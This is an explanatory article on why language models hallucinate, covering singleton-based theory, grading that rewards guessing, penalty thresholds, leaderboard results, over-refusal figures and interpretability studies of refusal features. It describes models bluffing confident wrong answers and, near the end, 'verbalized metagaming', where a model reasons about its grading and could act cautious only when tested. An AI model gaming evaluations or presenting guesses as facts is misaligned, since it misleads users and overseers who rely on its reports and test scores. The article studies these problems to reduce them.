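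Their counterexample is a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to anything they can't answer. If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it is badly calibrated as an imitation of its training text. It says "I don't know" where the text would give a birthday. The theorem therefore implies that a model that has seen only some of the facts must either make errors or stop matching the probabilities of the text.

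Putting more "I don't know" responses into the training text doesn't solve the problem. The theorem already allows for them, and the nearly optimal model described above reproduces them. But in ordinary text, "I don't know" reflects what the writer didn't know. Suppose writers decline to give obscure birthdays three times out of four. A calibrated model will decline equally often, and the rest of the time it will guess if the date wasn't in its training text. To be reliable, it would have to abstain whenever it lacks the fact, however often writers do.

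Post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know", and it doesn't have to preserve calibration. The theorem therefore explains why a base model makes up birthdays, but not why an assistant still does so after post-training. Kalai and colleagues attribute that mainly to grading that rewards guessing.

### Poor models and false text

Some errors occur even when the question contains all the information needed to answer it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It answered 2 or 3 every time, although there is only one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's assistant did similarly badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 counts such letters reliably by spelling the word out, so V3 probably failed because of how it handled a word it received as multi-letter tokens.

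Kalai and colleagues call this a poor model, meaning that the correct rule exists but the model can't represent it or hasn't learned it well. The clearest case is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from only the two before it. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind", and then the same sentence starting with "He". Its prediction depends only on "out of", so it gives each ending the same probability in both sentences. Its error rate across the two will be 50%, whatever those probabilities are. More training text wouldn't change this, but a design that can use the first word would.

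False training text is a more obvious cause of errors. If half the statements on some topic repeat a misconception, a calibrated base model will repeat it about half the time. The theorem excludes such errors because it assumes that all the text is true, but Kalai and colleagues expect them to raise the error rate in practice. These errors can be easier to fix than invented birthdays, because if the text also contains true statements on the topic, post-training can make the model favour them. Post-training has reduced how often models repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

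It isn't clear what causes invented references. Kalai and Vempala argued that most publications appear several times in training text, because authors and institutions list them and indexes copy them. If so, few would appear only once, and there would be no statistical need for a model to invent titles. They suggested limited capacity as another possible cause, since a network has to store a great deal besides titles. Limited capacity may explain the wrong titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, since a dissertation usually appears in at least a library catalogue and its author's CV.

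### Testing the link on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between singletons and false statements by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. Their simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data was 10,000 film records, each giving an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%.

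This fits the predicted direction but is a weak test of the exact bound. An error rate of 50% at a singleton rate of 100% is consistent with the bound only if miscalibration makes up the difference, and Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. They say they used the bound as a guide and did not check it strictly. A bigram model is also a poor model in the sense above. It predicts the year from the genre alone, so it can easily attach the wrong year to a film in its training data. Some of its errors may have come from its design rather than from unseen facts.

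The researchers then fine-tuned (trained further) four small pretrained models on invented biographies, with singleton rates ranging from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower singleton rates again went with fewer false statements. This setup is closer to how chatbots learn, but the facts were all of one simple kind and the models had already learned English.

In one experiment, researchers deliberately worsened the calibration of T5-Small, a model with a singleton rate of about 28%, by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in training. The rate of false statements fell by roughly 40% while miscalibration rose, as the theory allows. The model's accuracy when prompted for particular facts stayed about the same, although ordinary training would have continued to improve it.

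The method had mixed results in two versions of GPT-2, which are closer in design to today's chatbots. Repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them early reduced it by 8–10%. Miao and Kearns think that repetition shifts probability towards facts the model has learned well, and they warn that a model may keep returning to whichever facts its trainers repeated. It would then be wrong less often partly because its output covers a narrower range of topics.

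Kalai and Vempala are listed as the study's two reviewers, so it isn't a fully independent check of their theory. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) accepts the result and suggests that simple counts of training data could help estimate a well-calibrated model's hallucination rate. These experiments don't show that this works for a large commercial model.

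### Breadth against validity

A second line of theory leads to a similar tension without using singletons or calibration. In it, an algorithm sees more and more valid examples from an unknown language (here, any set of valid strings) and has to produce new ones.

Suppose the examples so far are 6, 12 and 24. The language might be the even numbers, the multiples of 3 or the multiples of 6. An algorithm that writes only multiples of 6 will be right in all three cases, but if the language is the even numbers, the algorithm will never write 2, 4 or 8. An algorithm that writes every even number will cover that language fully, but it will make errors if the language is the multiples of 3 or the multiples of 6.

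More examples would soon settle this puzzle, but for broad classes of languages, no amount of text is enough. A model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. This is Kalai and colleagues' summary of work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who formalised the problem in 2024, and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024). Researchers call an extreme loss of range mode collapse, a term from earlier image generators that kept producing the same few kinds of picture.

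Applied to chatbots, this suggests that one way to make fewer errors is to say less, and the model that always abstains is the extreme case. But these results describe what is possible as the number of examples grows without limit, and they can't be used to estimate how much range a real chatbot would have to give up to halve its errors.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) makes the choice less stark by considering how often errors occur. For some collections of languages, no algorithm can succeed if it may make only a finite number of errors, but one can if errors may continue forever, even if their share of the output shrinks to zero. The paper also finds that what an algorithm can generate depends on both the permitted error rate and the required breadth.

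### How realistic are the assumptions?

Kalai and Vempala argue that even a text as large as the web contains many facts that appear only once, so the singleton bound still matters. They point to unremarkable details that nobody repeats, such as those in the minutes of public meetings. They add that in many kinds of data, the share of items appearing exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

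They also point out that developers remove duplicates from training text. This creates more singletons but weakens the case for using them to estimate what is missing, because the butterfly method assumes that each example is an independent draw. If a program deletes all but one copy of a fact, the fact becomes a singleton even if it wasn't rare. Copying causes the opposite problem, because a hundred websites that reprint one obituary aren't a hundred independent sources for a birthday. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real training text doesn't consist of independent draws.

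The most important assumption is that unseen facts are unpredictable. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, states that the earlier theorem requires true statements to be rare among all possible statements and, after training, no unseen statement to be more likely to be true than another. Kalai and Vempala allow a looser version of the second condition, but concede that it fails if, for example, many people eat predictable lunches, because a model could then learn their habits and make fewer false statements about what they ate. Birthdays fit the assumption well, but many other facts fit it only partly, since they can be predicted from related facts, as a person's native language often can from their nationality.

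Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training text is true, that each fact has only one wording, and that users ask the same questions that the training text answers. They argue that these simplifications, if anything, make the bound too low, because relaxing any of them may lead to more errors.

That argument is convincing for false text but less so for answers to users' questions. The theorem weights each question by how often it comes up, so the error rate depends on what a user asks about. People who mostly ask about Einstein will see far fewer errors than the singleton rate suggests, while someone tracing obscure ancestors may see far more.

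The theorem also counts each response as either right or wrong. A biography with one false date counts the same as one that is false throughout, so a minimum error rate for long answers is a poor measure of how much of each answer a reader can trust.

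## Why does the model guess instead of saying it does not know?

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" where a base model would guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to do so because developers judge models by tests on which a guess may earn a point and "I don't know" never does. They compare the model to a student who bluffs in an exam and writes "September 30" when he knows only that the answer is "sometime in autumn". Students learn after they leave school that bluffing can have bad consequences, but developers continue to evaluate models mainly with exams.

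### Why a guess scores better

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving it earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Even if the model has no information about somebody's birthday, a guessed date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing earns about 0.003 points on average, which is still slightly more than abstaining.

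The general proof works the same way. Suppose there is a finite list of possible answers and at least one of them would earn the point. The probabilities the model gives to each answer being right must then add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is above zero. Giving that answer has an expected score above zero and abstaining scores zero, so abstaining is never the best response, however little the model knows. Kalai and colleagues note that this also holds for models that can search the web, because guessing still has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing useful.

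The proof assumes that "I don't know" is never the right answer. This assumption fails for BBQ, a test of social bias. In one of its examples, witnesses saw a Christian and a Muslim fleeing after a bomb exploded. The question is who probably planted it, and the right answer is that one can't tell.

Guessing can raise a model's leaderboard score substantially. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. Model A abstains on the other 40, while model B guesses and gets 12 right and 28 wrong. B scores 72% and A scores 60%, even though A gave no wrong answers. A developer who releases whichever model scores higher will release B.

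### How popular benchmarks grade

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in June 2025 and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading, with no credit for "I don't know". Eight of the ten came from two well-known leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions from dozens of fields.

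The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer containing a falsehood. Language models also grade several of the other benchmarks, and they sometimes accept long, incorrect solutions to mathematical problems, which gives bluffing a further advantage.

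The survey covers ten prominent benchmarks, not a random sample, and it describes how people score models, not how they train them. Kalai and colleagues concede in their summary for general readers that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations influence models indirectly, because developers want good scores on the tests for which they and their rivals publish results. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included results for several benchmarks of this kind. The survey is good evidence that developers had a reason to build models that guess, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing this reason explains.

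### Penalties with a stated threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to make errors cost points and to tell the model how many. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than a fraction t confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and an error would cost t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

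$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only if p is greater than t, so it pays to answer above the threshold and to abstain below it. The table compares a model that is 30% sure with one that is 80% sure:

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score at 30% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
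| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper's text prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Several Indian entrance exams have used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. Researchers had also tried them in tests designed specifically for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on to include the penalty and state it in the instructions.

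If the instructions leave out the penalty for errors, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be. A model that abstains whenever it is less than 75% sure will score well if each error is penalised 3 points and poorly if errors are not penalised. If the instructions state a threshold t, one model can do best at every threshold by answering only when its probability of being right is above t. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An auditor can test for it by comparing a model's accuracy and error rate at different thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

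This only works if the model can distinguish a guess with a 30% chance of being right from one with an 80% chance, and acts on the difference. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested whether Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, does this. The researchers measured its confidence in one phase and let it abstain in another, without telling it how confident it had to be to answer. Over 1,000 trials, it tended to answer when its confidence was above about 39% and abstain when it was below, though the change around that point was gradual.

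By the formula above, a threshold of 39% would be right if the penalty for an error were about 0.63 points. Gemma's threshold was therefore lower than it should be if an error lost as much as a right answer gained, but higher than the threshold of zero that would be right if errors had no penalty. When the researchers did state thresholds, Gemma abstained more often at the higher ones, but it gave its own confidence too little weight. After they raised the threshold by 10 percentage points, its confidence had to be about 15 points higher, rather than 10, for it to be as likely to answer as before. This is one model of moderate size, but the result suggests that an instruction can change how much a model guesses without making it follow the scoring rule exactly.

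### How rewards turn into guessing

Unlike a benchmark score, a reward in training changes the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can use the same right-or-wrong grade as a benchmark. In a common version, the model answers a question several times, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A model abstains in half of its attempts and guesses in the other half, and 30% of its guesses are right. Its guesses average 0.3 points, above the overall average of 0.15, so training will make guessing more likely. If the questions ask for birthdays, the model can carry over only the habit of naming a date to new ones. If wrong answers scored −3 instead, guesses would average −1.8, below the overall average of −0.9, and training would make abstaining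 more likely.

A right-or-wrong reward can also damage calibration. Suppose a calibrated model gives the four options in a multiple-choice question probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If it samples its answer from these probabilities, its chance of being right is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 30%. If it always picks the first option, its chance is 40%. The reward therefore favours giving the first option nearly all the probability, although that option is still right only 40% of the time. Pretraining discourages this because its penalty becomes very large when the model gives the true continuation almost no probability.

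The best-known evidence of such damage is the pair of GPT-4 charts from 2023 that Kalai and colleagues reprint. Charts of this kind show what share of a model's answers were right at each level of probability the model gave them. For a calibrated model, the points lie along the diagonal. GPT-4's points moved visibly away from it during reinforcement learning. But the charts cover only multiple-choice questions and one model, now several generations old. The 2025 tests described earlier are better evidence that post-training can still have this effect, including on questions with free-form answers.

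Training on example answers may add to the problem. Kalai and colleagues cite Gekhman and others (2024), who found that fine-tuning a model on new information could reduce hallucinations at first and then increase them. One plausible explanation is that examples containing facts the model hasn't learned train it to answer as though it had learned them.

### What human raters reward

Preference alignment can also favour guessing when the people who choose between responses miss some falsehoods, even if they dislike the ones they notice.

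Suppose a model is asked for someone's birthday, and raters compare "I don't know" with a date that has a 30% chance of being right. Suppose also that they prefer the date unless they find out it is wrong, and that they catch about half of the wrong dates. They will then choose the date in about 65% of comparisons, the 30% in which it is right and the 35% in which they miss the error. Training on these choices makes the model more likely to name a date, although 70% of its dates are wrong. If raters caught fewer than half of the wrong dates, they would choose the date in most comparisons even if it were almost never right.

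The same thing can happen to wording. If two responses give the same date but one adds "I think", a rater who can't check the date can judge only the wording, and may see the hesitation as a weakness. If enough raters do this, training removes "I think" from right and wrong answers alike, and readers can no longer use the wording to tell them apart.

Kalai and colleagues credit preference training with part of the reduction in common misconceptions, so it doesn't always make models less truthful. This is compatible with the account above, because a rater is much more likely to recognise a well-known misconception than a wrong birthday. The pressure to guess should be strongest on obscure facts, which are also the facts a model is least able to supply after pretraining.

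Developers can instruct raters differently. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behavior, ranks expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification above giving confident information that may be wrong. But such a rule changes a model only if the training rewards match it, and raters need time and sources to tell a correct answer from a confident guess.

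### Rewarding an honest statement of doubt

A model can also give its best guess and state how likely it is to be right. Right-or-wrong grading does not reward an honest estimate, but other scoring rules do. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Damani and others, *Beyond Binary Rewards*, on training models to reason about their uncertainty.

A standard way to reward honest confidence is to subtract a penalty based on the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. A model that states a confidence q between 0 and 1 gets 1 point for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the square of the difference between q and that number. If the answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model states 100% confidence, its expected score is 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4. If it states 30%, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21, which leaves an expected score of 0.09, the highest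 that any stated confidence can give for that answer.

Under this rule, a guess is still worth slightly more than nothing, so the model is trained to attach a low confidence level to a weak guess rather than keep quiet, and the user has to notice it. This can be awkward in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is "1/365 certain" of a birthday. Leaving out the day or asking the user for more information may be a more natural way to express doubt.

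So far, models' stated confidence has been a poor guide to their accuracy. The small models described earlier reported near-certainty almost regardless of whether they were right. Humanity's Last Exam measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy as a calibration error. In mid-2025, most models had an error above 70%, and every reported accuracy was below 30%. Kalai and colleagues warn against treating calibration error as a hallucination rate. A model that gave only false answers, each with a stated confidence of 0%, would have a calibration error of zero.

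### Accuracy, errors and abstentions

A single accuracy figure can't show how much a model guesses, because it doesn't separate errors from abstentions. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate overall but made nearly three times as many errors. When the models did answer, the newer one was right 46% of the time and the older one 24%. The newer model's answers were still wrong more often than right, so it would have lost points even at a threshold of 0.5.

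The company Artificial Analysis runs a larger comparison of current models, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A model's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the rule Kalai and colleagues propose with t = 0.5. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. This can be very different from the share of all questions that the model gets wrong.

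The table gives the split for several leading models. The launch version and v1.1 of the test contain different questions, so their results are not directly comparable. The error and abstention figures are calculated from the published scores, and a row may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Model and date of results | Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
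| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | v1 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | v1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' April results, but it gave about six wrong answers for every question on which it abstained or was partly right. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 10 percentage points above GPT-5.5's. It made fewer errors than GPT-5.5 mainly because it got more questions right, as it abstained only slightly more often. It was still wrong more than twice as often as it abstained.

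Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score in November, 54. Its accuracy was lower than Fable's, but it made far fewer errors, and its hallucination rate was 11%, against about 69% for Fable. Claude Opus 5.5 came second, with a net score of 48 at its maximum setting. Its accuracy there was at most 66%, the third-highest on the board, so it got at most about 18% wrong. By the same reasoning, GPT-6 Astra, which led in September with a net score of 44, got at most about 21% wrong.

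Accuracy and the tendency to guess can rise together within one family of models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it has to answer without looking anything up. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, so it ranks higher on accuracy even though its net score is slightly lower.

How often a model abstains also depends on the test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model said it was unsure on 55.2% of the questions in one multilingual test and answered 12.1% wrongly. It gave fewer wrong answers than any other model in the comparison, but we can't tell from one test how cautious it is on others.

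Low hallucination rates can also mislead, because a model that answers almost nothing will have one. In the September results, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Kalai and colleagues argue that a small model can find it easier to recognise its limits. A model that knows no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. But a model that abstained on every hard question without judging what it knew would get an equally low rate. In November, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score was too low for it to have answered more than half of the questions correctly.

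When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test a year earlier, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, but Claude models had the three lowest hallucination rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest, at 28%. The later results show that scoring that accounts for abstentions can rank models differently from accuracy alone, and that some developers have since built models that make very few errors on the test.

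It is less clear that mainstream testing has changed as Kalai and colleagues hoped. AA-Omniscience is a separate test, of the kind they considered insufficient on its own. Artificial Analysis also runs a legal benchmark that gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. That removes the benefit of padding a good answer with invented detail, but a model with no good answer still scores no worse for trying. Other prominent benchmarks on the same site, such as FrontierCode, grade the finished work by whether it would pass, so a model has little reason to say that it can't do the task.

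A good score on a test that penalises errors may also overstate how cautious a model is in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses what it calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. Such a model could abstain when errors lose points and guess when they don't. Testing it on ordinary requests that don't mention a penalty would help to detect this.

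### Do users want a model that abstains?

One objection to all this is that developers might have a reason to build models that guess, however benchmarks grade them. People use chatbots to get answers, and a model that said "I don't know" to half of their questions might lose them to a rival that always answered, even if the rival was often wrong.

The threshold formula helps show when that preference is reasonable. If a right answer is worth 1 to the user and an error does harm of L, the user benefits on average from seeing the model's answer whenever its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). Someone trying to remember the name of a film will recognise it at once, so a wrong suggestion does almost no harm and they should want the guess. For someone who will put a date into a legal document without checking it, an error may do nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. That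 user should want an answer only if the model is more than 90% sure.

On the SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini would be the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about 4% as much harm as a right answer does good. Very few people who ask a factual question and rely on the reply would put the harm lower. The choice between the two leading models in the November results is closer. Fable gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Fable is therefore better for a user if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Carbon is better otherwise.

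Users' immediate reactions are a poor guide to whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer. A user sees at once that the model has declined to answer, but may discover a false date much later or never. If users prefer a model's answers before checking them, that doesn't show they would accept the errors if they knew about them.

A model that abstains still withholds some answers it would have got right, and the published scores don't measure how many. If researchers made Gemini 4 Carbon answer the questions on which it had abstained and it got 10% right, its caution would be well judged for most purposes, but at 70% it would be withholding answers that many users would want. This percentage could also differ between fields, so a model that abstains sensibly about law might be too cautious about software.

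Developers' reports on over-refusal seldom show whether a model says "I don't know" too often, because the term usually means refusing a harmless request as though it were dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that Claude Opus 5.5 rarely over-refused benign requests, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra avoids unnecessary refusals better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model could do well on both measures and still say "I don't know" to questions it could have answered.

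Besides guessing outright or declining to answer, a chatbot can give only the part it is sure of, such as the university but not the year of a dissertation, or guess and say that it is guessing. Right-or-wrong grading gives such replies no credit for their honesty, even though they may be what a user would most want.

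## Does the model register that it is guessing?

A chatbot can warn its user that it is guessing only if something in its network differs between guesses and learned facts. Researchers have looked for such a difference by recording network activity while a model answers questions, and by testing whether models can predict their own mistakes. Both methods have found signals that separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but a network can contain such a signal without it affecting whether the model answers.

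### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues give the most detailed account of how a model comes to answer or decline, based on their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated part of the network with a substitute built from 30 million features, in which they could trace which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to a particular token. This gave them only hypotheses about the real network. The researchers tested these by turning the features up or down in Claude itself and checking whether its output changed as predicted.

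One test case was an unknown name, Michael Batkin. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, the model continued with "Pickleball", as a base model might. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and wrote that it couldn't find a definitive record of him.

Two groups of features had opposing effects on the first token of that apology. Features related to sports made the name of a sport more likely, while a group that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "can't answer" made "I apologize" more likely and had the stronger effect. Features that are active in any user-assistant chat directly activated the "can't answer" group, so declining seems to be the model's default. A group for unfamiliar names, which also seems to be active by default whenever a name appears, further strengthened the "can't answer" group.

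The model therefore has to override the default to give an answer. When it was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan activated features for known entities and known answers, which inhibited the "can't answer" group. The model then answered "Basketball".

Most of the interventions supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features was apparently not enough to stop it from naming Jordan's sport. The changes also had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean they have found only part of the mechanism.

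### A familiar name and the wrong paper

The same features help explain a false reference. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote it. The model attributed a real paper to the wrong person, so this is closer to a corrupted reference than a fabricated one.

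They then asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known member of their own group. The model replied that it couldn't confidently name one without verifying it. The "can't answer" features were active, as they had been for Batkin, and none of the "known answer" features were. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, the model made up an answer for Batson too, and the effect grew as they raised the features' activity.

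Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features that were active for the Jordan question were also active for the Karpathy question, though more weakly. They inhibited the features that would have led the model to decline to answer. When the researchers substantially suppressed these "known answer" and "known entity" features, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and the model eventually declined.

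Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to override the model's default of not answering, although the model couldn't recall a paper of his. Once it was going to answer, a famous paper in his field was a plausible choice. If the mechanism usually works this way, half-familiar subjects should be especially risky. An obscure name leaves the default in place, and the model usually knows enough about a very famous one, but a name in between may lead it to answer without knowing the facts. The wrong titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation might have arisen this way, though nobody seems to have traced those answers.

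Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist in some contexts, and don't claim to know how common these mechanisms are. They chose examples from the prompts on which the method had worked well, about a quarter of the total. The substitute network also reproduces the real one imperfectly. The Karpathy case is a single question to a small model released in 2024, so it is better evidence of how such an error can happen than of how most false references arise.

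### Known and unknown entities in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related signals in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest.

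A network represents each token as a long list of numbers. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break these lists down into fixed patterns, or directions, only a few of which are active for any one token. They scored each direction by the share of known entities on which it was active, minus the share of unknown ones. For example, a direction active on 80% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. They then picked the directions that scored high on all four types of entity, which ruled out any that responded to only one type, such as basketball players.

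The best "unknown" direction was active on "Michael Joordan", a film called "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The best "known" direction was active on the real versions. The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the "unknown" directions were active more often on these titles and the "known" directions less often.

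To find out whether the directions affected the models' answers, they added them to the network's activity:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers for a token, $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to add. Adding the "unknown" direction to questions about unknown entities made the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model decline to answer almost every time. Removing that direction from the network altogether made it decline much less often than usual. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had declined to answer a question about.

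The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The amounts added were also very large, roughly twice the size of the network's existing activity at that point, so the results show that the directions can control refusals, but not how strongly they do so in normal use.

The tool that found these directions was trained on the base model, yet the directions also affected refusals in the chat model. This suggests that the model learns to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar entities during pretraining, and that post-training links this distinction to refusing to answer. The "unknown" direction also seems to interfere with recall. Some parts of the network attend to a name to retrieve facts about it, and adding this direction reduced that attention, even for known entities.

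Ferrando and colleagues also asked the models questions of the form "Are you sure you know the movie…? Answer yes or no." The smaller model tended to answer "Yes" even for entities it didn't know, and adding the directions shifted its answer only slightly. Its network separated known from unknown entities far better than its yes-or-no answers did.

A model can recognise an entity without having the particular fact a user wants, as the Karpathy case shows. The researchers therefore also looked for directions that could predict errors on individual questions, using only questions that a chat model had answered. In an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the direction that best predicted errors was also active on news text about things not yet known, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The researchers measured its activity before the model began its answer, so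 it could in principle have served as a warning.

Its AUROC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups, was 0.73. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the score would rank the wrong one as more likely to be an error about 73% of the time. A useless score would do this 50% of the time, and a perfect one 100%. The score gave some warning of errors but was unreliable, and the model answered all of these questions anyway.

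### Neurons that predict errors

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, studied individual neurons, the basic units of the network. They asked a model each trivia question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote the words containing the answer. They then trained a simple classifier on these measurements to tell right answers from wrong ones, with a penalty that removed all but the most useful neurons.

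The neurons that pointed towards a wrong answer, which they called H-neurons, made up less than 0.1% of the total. In Mistral-7B, there were about 35 for every 100,000 neurons. The table shows how often the classifier was right for four of the six models, with the result for an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in brackets:

| Model | TriviaQA (general trivia) | BioASQ (biomedicine) | Invented entities |
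|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

One question about an invented entity was who manufactures a medicine called "volor pri octacap". Any confident answer to such a question is made up, so these questions are the clearest test of whether the neurons detect guessing. The neurons did well in most of the models, but worse than random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

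Gao and colleagues then scaled the activity of the H-neurons to between zero and three times its normal level. Higher activity generally made the models more compliant. They were more likely to accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, and to give up a correct answer when a user wrongly challenged it. They also followed misleading text in the prompt and harmful instructions more often. The trend was not always steady. Gemma-3-4B, for instance, first became more likely to agree with wrong corrections as activity rose, and then less likely.

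These results fit the researchers' view that the neurons promote compliance in general. If so, high activity in an H-neuron may reflect a tendency to supply whatever the user asked for, rather than a record that the answer is a guess. The neurons also predicted errors in the base models, and post-training changed them relatively little. So rewards for guessing in post-training are unlikely to have created the neurons, though those rewards may strengthen the behaviour in other ways.

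### Do the neurons detect guessing in general?

If H-neurons carried a general signal of guessing, a classifier trained on one field should work on others. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested this with five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and six fields: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. Classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the field they were trained on, but only 0.563 on other fields. In one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions, which means it usually ranked right and wrong answers in the wrong order.

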